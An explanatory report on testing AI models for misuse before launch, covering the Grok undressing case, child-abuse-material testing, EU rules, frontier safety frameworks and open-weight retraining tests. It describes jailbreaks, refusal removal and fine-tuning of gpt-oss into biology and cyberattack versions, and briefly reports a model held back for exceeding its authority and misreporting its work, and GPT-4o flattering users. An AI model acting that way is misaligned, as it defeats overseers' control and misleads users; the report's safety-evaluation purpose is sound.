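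Without the last row of the table, a developer could easily cheat with a feature that refuses everything, since it would pass the other four rows. The developer would then loosen it after launch, when customers complained, probably without repeating the tests.

Suppose testers make 2,000 disguised attempts to get the feature to undress someone in an image, and 10 succeed. That 0.5% success rate is above the 0.2% limit, so the feature fails its criterion. As with jailbreaks, repeated tries raise the chance of success. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 10% of the time, so testers should also report how many sessions end in a harmful image when the user keeps trying.

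The number of harmful images depends on volume as well as the failure rate. At 420,000 images a day, if 1% of requests were attempts to undress someone, a failure rate of 0.5% would produce about 21 such images daily. With no safeguard there would be about 4,200. The people who approve the launch should decide whether 21 is acceptable, and they should see the daily number as well as the percentage.

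Fraud is harder to test one request at a time. A message asking a customer to confirm a payment is legitimate if a bank sends it, so a refusal test on such messages would mostly measure how often the model refuses legitimate requests. Testers learn more by simulating a whole scheme, such as using one account to generate 500 personalised messages in the name of the same bank, and recording when the system reacts.

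The service that distributes a model's output also needs a review. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to properly assess the risk of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that the examples included AI-generated or manipulated content impersonating public figures. Meta can still contest the findings. A company that owns both an AI model and an advertising system should test them together, from the first prompt to the published advert.

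### Grok's image-editing feature

On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's social network, X, offered users a feature for altering real photos with Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Users could have Grok remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, according to a report from The Independent republished in Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Simple prompts such as "remove her clothes" worked, according to AFP's report on SpaceDaily.

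The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of all the images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

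Not all of the 3 million images are cases of abuse. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains that CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed underwear or swimwear, and Musk reposted a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that CCDH didn't examine the prompts or original photos, or determine whether anyone had consented.

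CCDH also estimated that 23,338 of the images were sexualised depictions of children, which corresponds to about 101 images in the sample. Because of sampling error alone, the true total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 (more than 1,700 a day) to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could move it further.

A second group found a similar pattern with different data. AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and 53% showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Of these images, 81% showed people presenting as women. The two groups' percentages aren't directly comparable because their definitions and dates differ, but an unusual sample is unlikely to explain both results.

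X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January, which reduced the number of people who could use it but didn't change what it would produce. Further technical restrictions followed on 14 January, 16 days after launch. xAI said these applied to all Grok users (Muvija M, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*, Reuters, 2026). But the standalone Grok app still undressed people in photos, according to Engadget. Reuters also found that Grok produced such images when told that the person hadn't consented (*UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, The News International, 2026). A fix therefore needs the same tests as the original feature, on every product that uses the model.

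### The test that would have caught it

A small test would have shown the problem, because plain requests worked without a jailbreak. Five adult volunteers could have supplied photos, and a tester could have tried the 20 most obvious requests on each in an afternoon. If xAI did run such a test, the failure was its decision to launch.

A small trial release would have been a second chance to catch the problem. If 65% of images are sexualised, a random sample of 100 will contain about 65. Early users might have made fewer than later ones, who were copying a trend, but even if the share had been only 3%, a sample of 100 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one. The images of children were rarer, at about one in 200. Reviewers would have needed to check around 600 images for a 95% chance of finding one, which a small team could do in a day.

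The EU's Digital Services Act also required X, as a very large platform, to assess the risks its service creates. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports, although it had built the chatbot into its service. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

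An annual report is too slow to catch a feature that causes a scandal within days of launch. The UK's Online Safety Act is better suited to this, since it requires an updated risk assessment before any significant change to a service. The regulator, Ofcom, is investigating whether X met that duty, among others (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). A developer could adopt the same rule internally and require a feature review whenever a product gains the ability to alter pictures of real people, imitate their voices or post its output in public.

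### How regulators responded

Several countries banned Grok, starting with Indonesia and Malaysia. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The law soon limited the investigation. On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Act covers services where users interact, search services and services that produce pornographic material, so Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The Digital Services Act also leaves a gap, since it applies to Grok as part of X but may not cover separate undressing apps, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate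 AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*.

In February, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of Grok on X, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom began after millions of images had appeared, but a developer can run a similar test before launch.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with another update due before the end of the year. After nine months, Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding. The European Commission's investigation of X, begun in January, was also unresolved when Vergnolle wrote in December. People harmed by a feature that lasted 16 days in its original form may wait more than a year for a ruling, so their most important protection is the developer's launch decision.

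### OpenAI's restricted voice-cloning preview

In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that imitates a speaker from a 15-second recording, but gave access only to a small group of partners. The partners agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent, to get explicit permission from the original speaker, and to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI added a watermark to the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

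OpenAI also said a wider release would need a way to check that the speaker was knowingly adding their own voice, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy. Developers can use both as launch criteria for a feature without making the model less capable.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI still had not opened voice cloning to everyone. Over nearly two years, it had widened access by offering custom voices to approved business customers, whom it could identify. It had also built its consent rule into the product by requiring these customers to supply a recording of the speaker giving consent.

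The comparison with Grok has limits. Other companies already sold voice cloning in 2024, so fraudsters could use those services instead, and OpenAI's caution did more to prevent abuse of its own tool than to reduce voice fraud in general. No count of cloned-voice frauds shows how much the restriction prevented. The restriction also meant that people who had lost their voices through illness had to wait or use another service. xAI could have restricted Grok's feature in a similar way at first, letting users edit only photos of themselves until the safeguards had passed their tests.

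### Testing for child sexual abuse material

Testers can't simply ask an image model for sexual images of children and count how often it complies. In the UK, making an indecent image of a child is a crime even if a computer generates it. US federal law also covers computer-generated images that look like real children. Developers have no general exemption for good intentions, so a test that produces such an image could be an offence, and so could storing the image as evidence.

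Developers can test parts of the system instead:

- They can disconnect the image generator and send abusive requests only to the filter that reads prompts. The test shows whether the filter blocks the request, and no image exists afterwards. Lawyers should still approve the wording, since some countries also restrict written material.
- They can check separately whether the model produces sexual images of fictional adults and whether it depicts children in ordinary scenes. If it does both, testers should assume it could combine them.
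- They can test age recognition on ordinary clothed photos, used with permission. If the feature undresses adults, its estimate of age may be the only thing protecting a 16-year-old, so it needs a wide margin.
- An organisation that lawfully holds known abuse images can run the developer's output filter on them and return only the scores.

None of these tests shows what the finished product does with a real request. The product might fail even if each part passes its own test, for example because the prompt filter doesn't check instructions written inside an uploaded picture. The safest way to deal with that uncertainty is to block all sexual edits of real people, which removes most of the need to guess ages.

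In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorised testers, including AI developers and child-protection organisations, check whether models can produce such material. The announcement did not authorise anyone to begin testing. The ordinary offences still apply to a tester unless the power is in force and an authorisation covers both the organisation and the planned work.

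Images of child sexual abuse can also enter a model's training data unnoticed. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries suspected of linking to such images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images. Developers had trained image models on parts of the dataset, including versions of Stable Diffusion that people kept sharing after one host withdrew them. To avoid looking at the images, the researchers compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, used classifiers to find more suspected images, and had a Canadian child-protection organisation verify matches.

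The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million. Someone checking 100,000 random images by hand would have roughly a 5% chance of finding even one, so spot checks are almost worthless. A developer has to compare every image with fingerprint lists from child-protection organisations before training, and preferably before storing the images. Fingerprints find only known material, so the researchers also needed classifiers, and their count is best read as a minimum.

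LAION, the nonprofit that created the dataset, took it offline and in August 2024 published a cleaned version, without 2,236 links that matched lists of suspected material. Anyone with an old copy still had those links, and the cleaning didn't change models already trained on the original dataset.

Removing abuse images from the training data is necessary, but a model may still be able to make new ones by combining what it learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. Developers can reduce this risk by excluding one of the two from the training data. Pornography is usually easier to exclude, because people have many legitimate reasons to depict children with a general-purpose image model and fewer to depict sex.

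### The EU ban from 2 December 2026

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material and systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amended wording.

A company may not put a system on the market if the system's purpose is to produce such material. The ban also covers general tools that lack adequate safeguards if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that can be obtained without significant technical changes. Users break the rule only if they intentionally use a system to make the material.

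The explanatory text in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests safeguards such as data cleaning, refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate under this text if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, including when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways. The text sets no maximum failure rate. A developer will therefore find it hard to defend a launch without dated results from tests like those in the feature review.

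The law still allows companies to develop the technical capabilities, and it makes an exception for child abuse material where national law recognises a "without right" defence. Countries could therefore authorise testing, but the exception alone doesn't authorise anyone to test.

The ban on intimate imagery is also narrower than the harm in the Grok case. It covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, but excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts don't show. A fake picture of a politician in an ordinary bikini would generally fall outside the ban, although CCDH's analysis counted such pictures as sexualised. Developers should base their launch criteria on what would humiliate or frighten the person in the picture, and treat the law as the minimum.

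Companies that violate the EU's ban on AI undressing apps can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission has published draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, and has asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep these apps off their services. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to research reported in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national regulators meant to enforce the ban.

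## From test results to a release decision

After testing, someone has to use the results to decide what to do with the model. Developers have other options besides releasing it or withholding it, and each option suits a different finding.

| Finding | Option it supports | What to check first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The unguarded model gives little harmful help, even after serious elicitation | Release | Whether new tools or later training could change the result |
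| The unguarded model is dangerous, but its safeguards hold under attack | Release with added safeguards | How much legitimate work the safeguards block, and whether a thief could reach the parameters |
| Defenders and attackers make the same requests, so no filter can separate them | Limit to vetted users | Who does the vetting, and what happens if a customer shares an account |
| One function causes most of the harm | Remove the feature | Whether users can get the same result another way |
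| The tests are incomplete, or a safeguard has a fault that engineers know how to fix | Delay | Which result will end the delay |
| The model complies too easily, or has a harmful skill its users don't need | Retrain | Whether there is time to repeat the tests, since retraining produces a different model |
| No available safeguard brings the risk within the limit | Shelve | Whether staff may keep using the model, and who guards the parameters |

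Developers often combine these options. OpenAI launched Astra as a general product but limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. A programme for defenders, called Daybreak Blue, was to follow. OpenAI also has the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

The choice depends partly on which protection failed in testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists three claims that can justify releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. Robustness means users cannot get harmful help out of the model. Usage monitoring means the company will catch misuse before it does too much damage. Trust-based access means the people who have the model will not misuse it.

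If testers can get past the model's refusals but an attacker would still need weeks of further questions to do harm, good monitoring may be enough to justify a release. If a single answer could do the harm, monitoring would catch it too late, and the developer must either repair the refusals or restrict access to people it trusts.

### Staged release

OpenAI's best-known early staged release was GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a small version in February. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could stop the release at any stage but could not take back what it had already published.

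The stages for Astra were much shorter. Organisations in an OpenAI access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days are enough to notice a filter that blocks ordinary work, but rare misuse is much harder to find. If one user in 10,000 wants to misuse a model, a first group of 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including one.

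Vetting makes it less likely that a trial with trusted users will include attackers. The trial therefore reveals more about false alarms than about resistance to attack, and the developer still needs a red team to test that resistance. The developer should also write down what must happen before the next group gets access, so that the date doesn't simply follow the marketing plan. For example, it might require staff to have reviewed 2,000 sessions and to have fixed and retested every serious jailbreak.

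### The rules at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, appears to be the latest published. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a revision of the framework. The company has since described new practices, such as the safety review at each stage.

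The framework applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Fraud and fake sexual images fall under other policies. A company can therefore follow a framework like this and still release a feature that turns photos of people into fake nudes.

For severe misuse, the decision goes through five steps:

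1. Staff run automated tests, with scores set in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
2. The group decides whether the model has reached the High or Critical threshold, or asks for deeper tests such as expert red-teaming.
3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a second report. It covers the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the risk that remains.
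4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other conditions.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. A safety committee of the board can review it, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group is less independent than its role in this process suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group's participation. In this process, only the board can stop a chief executive who wants to launch. An outsider should therefore ask whether the board's committee saw the evidence before the launch or only afterwards.

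OpenAI's standard for safeguards is also vague. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework gives no figure for what is sufficient, so two honest reviewers could read the same jailbreak results and make opposite recommendations. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the general direction of the misuse safeguards but says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

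The rule for Critical models had a larger gap when OpenAI needed it. In April 2025, the company had not yet specified what safeguards such a model would need, so the framework requires it to halt further development until it has done so. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, it paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued some of the rest. On 1 September, it declared the model Critical and its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement.

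Astra had safeguards, and OpenAI described many of them publicly. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI had added protections, but they had no earlier published standard for a Critical model to compare them with. They therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had added as many as it would have required before it had a finished model to sell.

### The rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The version in force when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 gave the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to share their decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors.

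Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026 and relies more on regular risk reports and published plans for safety work. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, a change that depends partly on what rivals do. The policy alone no longer determines when the company must pause, so anyone judging its decision to release a recent model also needs that model's risk report.

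Google updated its Frontier Safety Framework to version 3.1 in April 2026, and this was still the newest version on 23 September. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the trade site PPC Land, reports that the update adds tracked capability levels to the existing critical levels and alert thresholds. The new levels cover significant but not severe harm and call for proportionate precautions.

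A model just below a threshold may get no extra protection, a common weakness that the tracked levels address. Google defines one tracked level for weapons and another for a model's ability to act without its overseers noticing. It defines none for cyberattacks, so the alert threshold is their only marker below the critical one.

For models that reach the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Version 3.1 also recommends stronger protection against theft by criminals and dishonest employees. Under the February 2025 edition, a model at a critical level could go on general release only after a corporate governance body had found its safety case adequate. The company therefore approves its own releases, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

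### When tests cannot rule out danger

All three companies have added precautions because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. Under this rule, anyone who wants fewer safeguards must show that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI acted quickly with Astra. The worrying results arrived over a few days, and the company reached its conclusion the night before it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

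A developer can also apply the rule before it has any results. In December 2025, OpenAI was already assuming that its new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). The following February, it released the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks, so its engineers had about eight weeks to prepare.

The rule causes false alarms, and their number depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Suppose a test has a threshold of 60%, and a harmless model's true score is 52%. The testers may rule out danger only if the top of their 95% margin of error is below 60%. With 100 tasks, the margin is about 10 points either way, and the testers would fail to clear the model about 60% of the time. With 400 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 5 points, and they would fail to clear it only about 10% of the time.

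A developer that complains about false alarms can often reduce them by paying for a larger test, which gives a more precise score. But more tasks will not correct a score that is too low because the testers failed to elicit the model's best performance. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

False alarms also affect people outside the company, because some flaws that defenders might have fixed stay open while a mistaken restriction lasts. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

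*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a reason to accept more risk with models that stay on the developer's servers. People will probably misuse such a model on a small scale first, and the developer can then withdraw it. This reasoning works well when the risk is fraud, where early cases are common and each does limited harm. It is much weaker for the dangers in OpenAI's framework, which the company selects partly because they are immediate or impossible to reverse. It also works only if somebody notices the small cases.

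A developer that takes a precaution under uncertainty needs to run further tests that could show whether to keep or lift it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

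Experts then tested the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding in 25 days. If the new tests had shown that the model could not do this, the same process should have ended in a written decision to lift the restrictions.

### Seven decisions compared

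The public record contains several different responses to worrying results.

| Model | Finding | Action | Length of delay | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Convincing text could help with fake news and spam | Staged release, smallest version first | About nine months | OpenAI, before it had a framework |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Anthropic could not clearly rule out help with biological weapons | Release with stricter protections | None announced | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy of the time |
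| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Could find unknown flaws in major software | Access first for selected companies and organisations, so that they could fix flaws | About four months, by Amodei's account | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Critical cyber capability, at first not ruled out and later confirmed | Pause of some work, added safeguards, advanced functions for vetted users | Launch 27 days after the first public warning; total delay not stated | OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate, under its framework |
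| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | Google could not rule out that the model was approaching two misuse thresholds | Added safeguards, restricted access | No end date at the announcement | Google |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Exceeded its authority and reported poorly to users | Held back | Open-ended | OpenAI |
| New Anthropic frontier models (November 2026) | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | General release on hold | Until the classifiers improve | Anthropic |

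The delays are hard to compare because the public rarely knows the original launch date. The extra delay for Astra could be shorter than 27 days, since that period includes work OpenAI would have done anyway, or longer if the company had already postponed the launch before the warning.

OpenAI released Astra to the public despite its Critical rating, calling it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. Google was more restrictive with Argon, although the finding was less definite. It withheld the model from the public at first, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

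GPT-6.1 Astra should not be counted among models held back over misuse. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the company's standard for staying within its authority or for telling users what work it had done. Filters against malicious users would not have fixed those faults. On 18 November, OpenAI still cited the model as an example of one it had held back.

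The table covers only decisions that companies announced. It leaves out models that a company quietly dropped or released after a close internal argument, so it can't show how often a bad test result leads to a delay.

### Anthropic's hold on releases

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described three separate Anthropic measures, which some reports treated as one. The company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful use, were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited how widely its own staff could use one frontier model, and delayed the start of training its next model from November to January.

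The six-week delay applies only to training the next model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company was pausing the release of its latest model and that the delay gave researchers six more weeks. A reader would conclude that the finished model was due six weeks late. Scripps News and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguish the pause in release from the delay in training.

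Anyone judging whether Anthropic acted on its tests needs to distinguish the release hold from the training delay. The release hold followed a finding about misuse and should end when the classifiers improve. The training delay was a general precaution. Neither measure requires the other, since Anthropic can train a new model while it withholds a finished one.

The hold also did not stop all of Anthropic's releases that autumn. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Business Today reported that the hold covered "some" frontier models. The announcement gives no start date for the hold, so the November updates may have come before it. Alternatively, Anthropic may have judged its existing classifiers adequate for them.

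Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when the work is good enough. The blog finds some support for the delay in the company's stock-market filing of 26 October, which mentioned a postponement of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk. But that evidence concerns the training delay, and to check the release hold an outsider would need the names of the models, the start date, the score the classifiers must reach and the person who will certify it.

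### How decisions go wrong

After seeing a result, a developer can in effect move a threshold without changing the number, by deciding that a target system was not "hardened" enough to count or by replacing a test that the model did too well on. Such changes are sometimes right. OpenAI, for example, had a good reason to replace ExploitBench, and the new test led to a stricter conclusion. A change that permits the launch deserves much more suspicion, and the developer should record the results under both the old and new tests.

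OpenAI passes part of this check in its handling of Astra. Eleven days after the first warning about the model, it announced that it would revise its framework, which was an awkward time to change the rules. But the definition of Critical that it applied on 1 September matches the one from April 2025, so it did not raise the capability threshold to let Astra through. It is less clear whether OpenAI passes on safeguards, because it had published no standard for them at the Critical level.

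Decisions also go wrong when the people responsible for a launch judge whether their own work is safe. Although they know the model best, they also have the most to lose from a delay. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026 and assigned the team's subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the research leaders for each subject all report to its head of safety.

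In both accounts, different people are in charge of biological and cyber risks. That may bring in more expertise, and it is better for them to share a manager in the safety department than one who runs the product. But if no single team sees all the evidence, somebody else has to notice when several modest risks add up. An outsider could ask who did that for Astra, whose first warning came about a week after the reported change.

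The last common mistake is to treat the absence of reported harm as evidence that no harm occurred. In November 2019, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2. People were running their own copies by then, so the company could not see most of what they did. Its statement was true but revealed little about how much misuse there had been.

The value of a statement that there is "no known misuse" depends on how likely the developer was to detect misuse. Suppose 20 people misuse a model, and the developer has a 5% chance of detecting each of them. The chance that it detects nobody is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If it had a 50% chance of detecting each person, the chance of detecting nobody would be about one in a million. A report that mentions "no known misuse" should therefore estimate how much misuse the monitoring would have caught, preferably using a test in which staff or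 contractors pretended to be abusers.

### The decision record

A decision record is a short document that the decision-maker signs before launch. The safety case is the argument that the model is safe enough, and the record shows the decision based on it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats deployment as a matter of degree, from access for certain users to publishing the parameters. A safety case for releasing a model to 200 vetted defenders therefore can't justify a public launch, so the record has to state exactly which release it covers.

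*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) works through an example of a safety argument for advanced AI that includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The decision record can be much simpler. This one is for an invented model with worrying cyber skills:

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | Checkpoint 41 with filter version 7, for the public chat service; no customer may retrain it |
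| Capability evidence | 57% without safeguards; threshold 60%, margin of error 5 points |
| Safeguard evidence | 3,000 jailbreak attempts by 40 testers; two succeeded, and both fail after repairs |
| What remains uncertain | Better tools might take the model past 60% |
| Decision | Treat the threshold as reached; give network-attack tools only to 200 vetted defenders |
| Dissent | The head of the red team wanted three more weeks, because no tester had worked for longer than five days |
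| Answer to the dissent | Launch now, but pay two testers to continue for a month; any serious success closes the tools |
| Conditions | Staff review urgent alerts within 30 minutes; after two failures in a week, the head of security closes the tools |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive, on the advice of a reviewer who does not report to the product team |
| Expiry | 90 days after launch, or at the first major change |

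The evidence should include results that count against the decision, and it should identify the version that the developer will ship. Rijo notes that Google treats checkpoints and versions as the same model if their basic abilities come from the same original training run. This avoids repeated work, but a record that names only the model family could cover a version that nobody tested.

Dissenters should record their objections in their own words, because a summary by the person they disagree with will usually sound weaker. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary, but it has no explicit rule that dissent must be recorded. If an objection later turns out to be right, a written record shows whether the decision-maker had a reasonable answer at the time.

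A condition needs a number, a named person and a consequence. "We will monitor the situation closely" has none of these, so nobody can check whether the company has kept its promise. In the example, an outsider with access to the alert log could do so every week.

Approvals should expire because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model that has not changed. The developer can work out the expiry date from how far the model scores below the threshold, as it does for checkpoints. If better prompts and tools have been adding about 2 points a month to the scores of similar models, a 12-point margin would last six months, so a cautious developer might have the approval expire after three.

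Some changes should end the approval at once. OpenAI requires a new review if a change in how it offers a model means the old reports no longer reasonably apply. Its examples include letting customers retrain the model, publishing its parameters and adding significant features. The record should also include what happens if nobody renews the approval by the set date. Access could shrink automatically to the vetted group, which would give the product team a strong reason to finish the new tests on time.

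## Testing models whose weights will be published

An approval can expire only if the developer still controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters learned in training, anyone can keep a copy and run it for years. The developer therefore has to do nearly all its misuse testing before publication. Because people can alter the published model, the developer also has to test what a determined user could turn it into.

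### What the developer gives up

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August and that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If someone had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI couldn't have recalled the downloaded copies.

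The case of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, shows how little it helps to withdraw a model after release. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, people discovered that the model could produce child sexual abuse material only after it was released. It was eventually taken down, but it still circulates widely. Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making such material. Discovering the problem before release could have kept the model off the internet, rather than just making it harder to find.

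Publishing the weights also removes two of the three grounds on which OpenAI's framework allows the release of a dangerous model, leaving only robustness against attempts at misuse. The developer can't monitor what people do on their own machines, and it can't choose who has the model.

The safeguards on published models are not robust, because users can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models altered by one popular method to stop them refusing requests, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). One skilled person can alter a model and share it with thousands of people who couldn't do so themselves.

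Researchers have tried to make models that still refuse harmful requests and still lack dangerous knowledge after someone retrains them. The best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Filtering the training data held up much better in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, but nobody has shown that it would stop a well-funded group.

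A company that runs an open model for its customers can add its own filters and monitoring. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore argue, in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that openness alone doesn't determine how risky a system is. That is true of the company's own service, but its safeguards don't stop an attacker who downloads the weights and runs the model at home.

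### What the test has to measure

Developers of open models have often reported how frequently the model refuses unsafe requests. This refusal rate is very weak evidence about the risk of severe misuse. The published version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and to perform better at biology, it scored above 20%, the approximate level of experts.

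A useful test starts with a copy of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Testers then train it further for the dangerous task, give it the tools an attacker would have, and compare the result with the threshold. They should state in advance what budget and skill they assume the attacker has, since someone with unlimited money could train a dangerous model from scratch.

The safety margin also has to last longer for open models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers set more conservative capability thresholds for these models, because later controls can't make up for a mistake. In the earlier example of an expiring approval, the margin lasted six months. The developer of a closed model can retest in the fifth month and restrict access, but an open model's margin has to cover every improvement people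 will make for as long as they use it. Scores may not keep rising at the same pace, but the developer should publish an estimate of how far they will rise.

Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which the developer offers partial access before publishing the weights. While the model runs on the developer's own servers for a few months, the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change the model or cancel the release. Staged deployment doesn't replace the retraining test, because customers of a hosted service can't do everything that people with the weights can.

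Open models that make images or voices need a simpler test for everyday abuse. The developer should assume that users will remove every filter and watermark, and test the model without them. If it makes convincing nudes of real people, users will be able to make them after release, when the only remaining protection is what the developer kept the model from learning.

### How OpenAI retrained gpt-oss

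OpenAI ran the most detailed published test of this kind before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. The attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further.

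The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. They found that this cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without necessarily reducing its general ability. They then specialised one version in biology and another in cyberattacks. They trained the biology version to use a web browser and gave it expert data, with extra practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures, where it was weakest. They trained the cyberattack version on 264 hacking challenges and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

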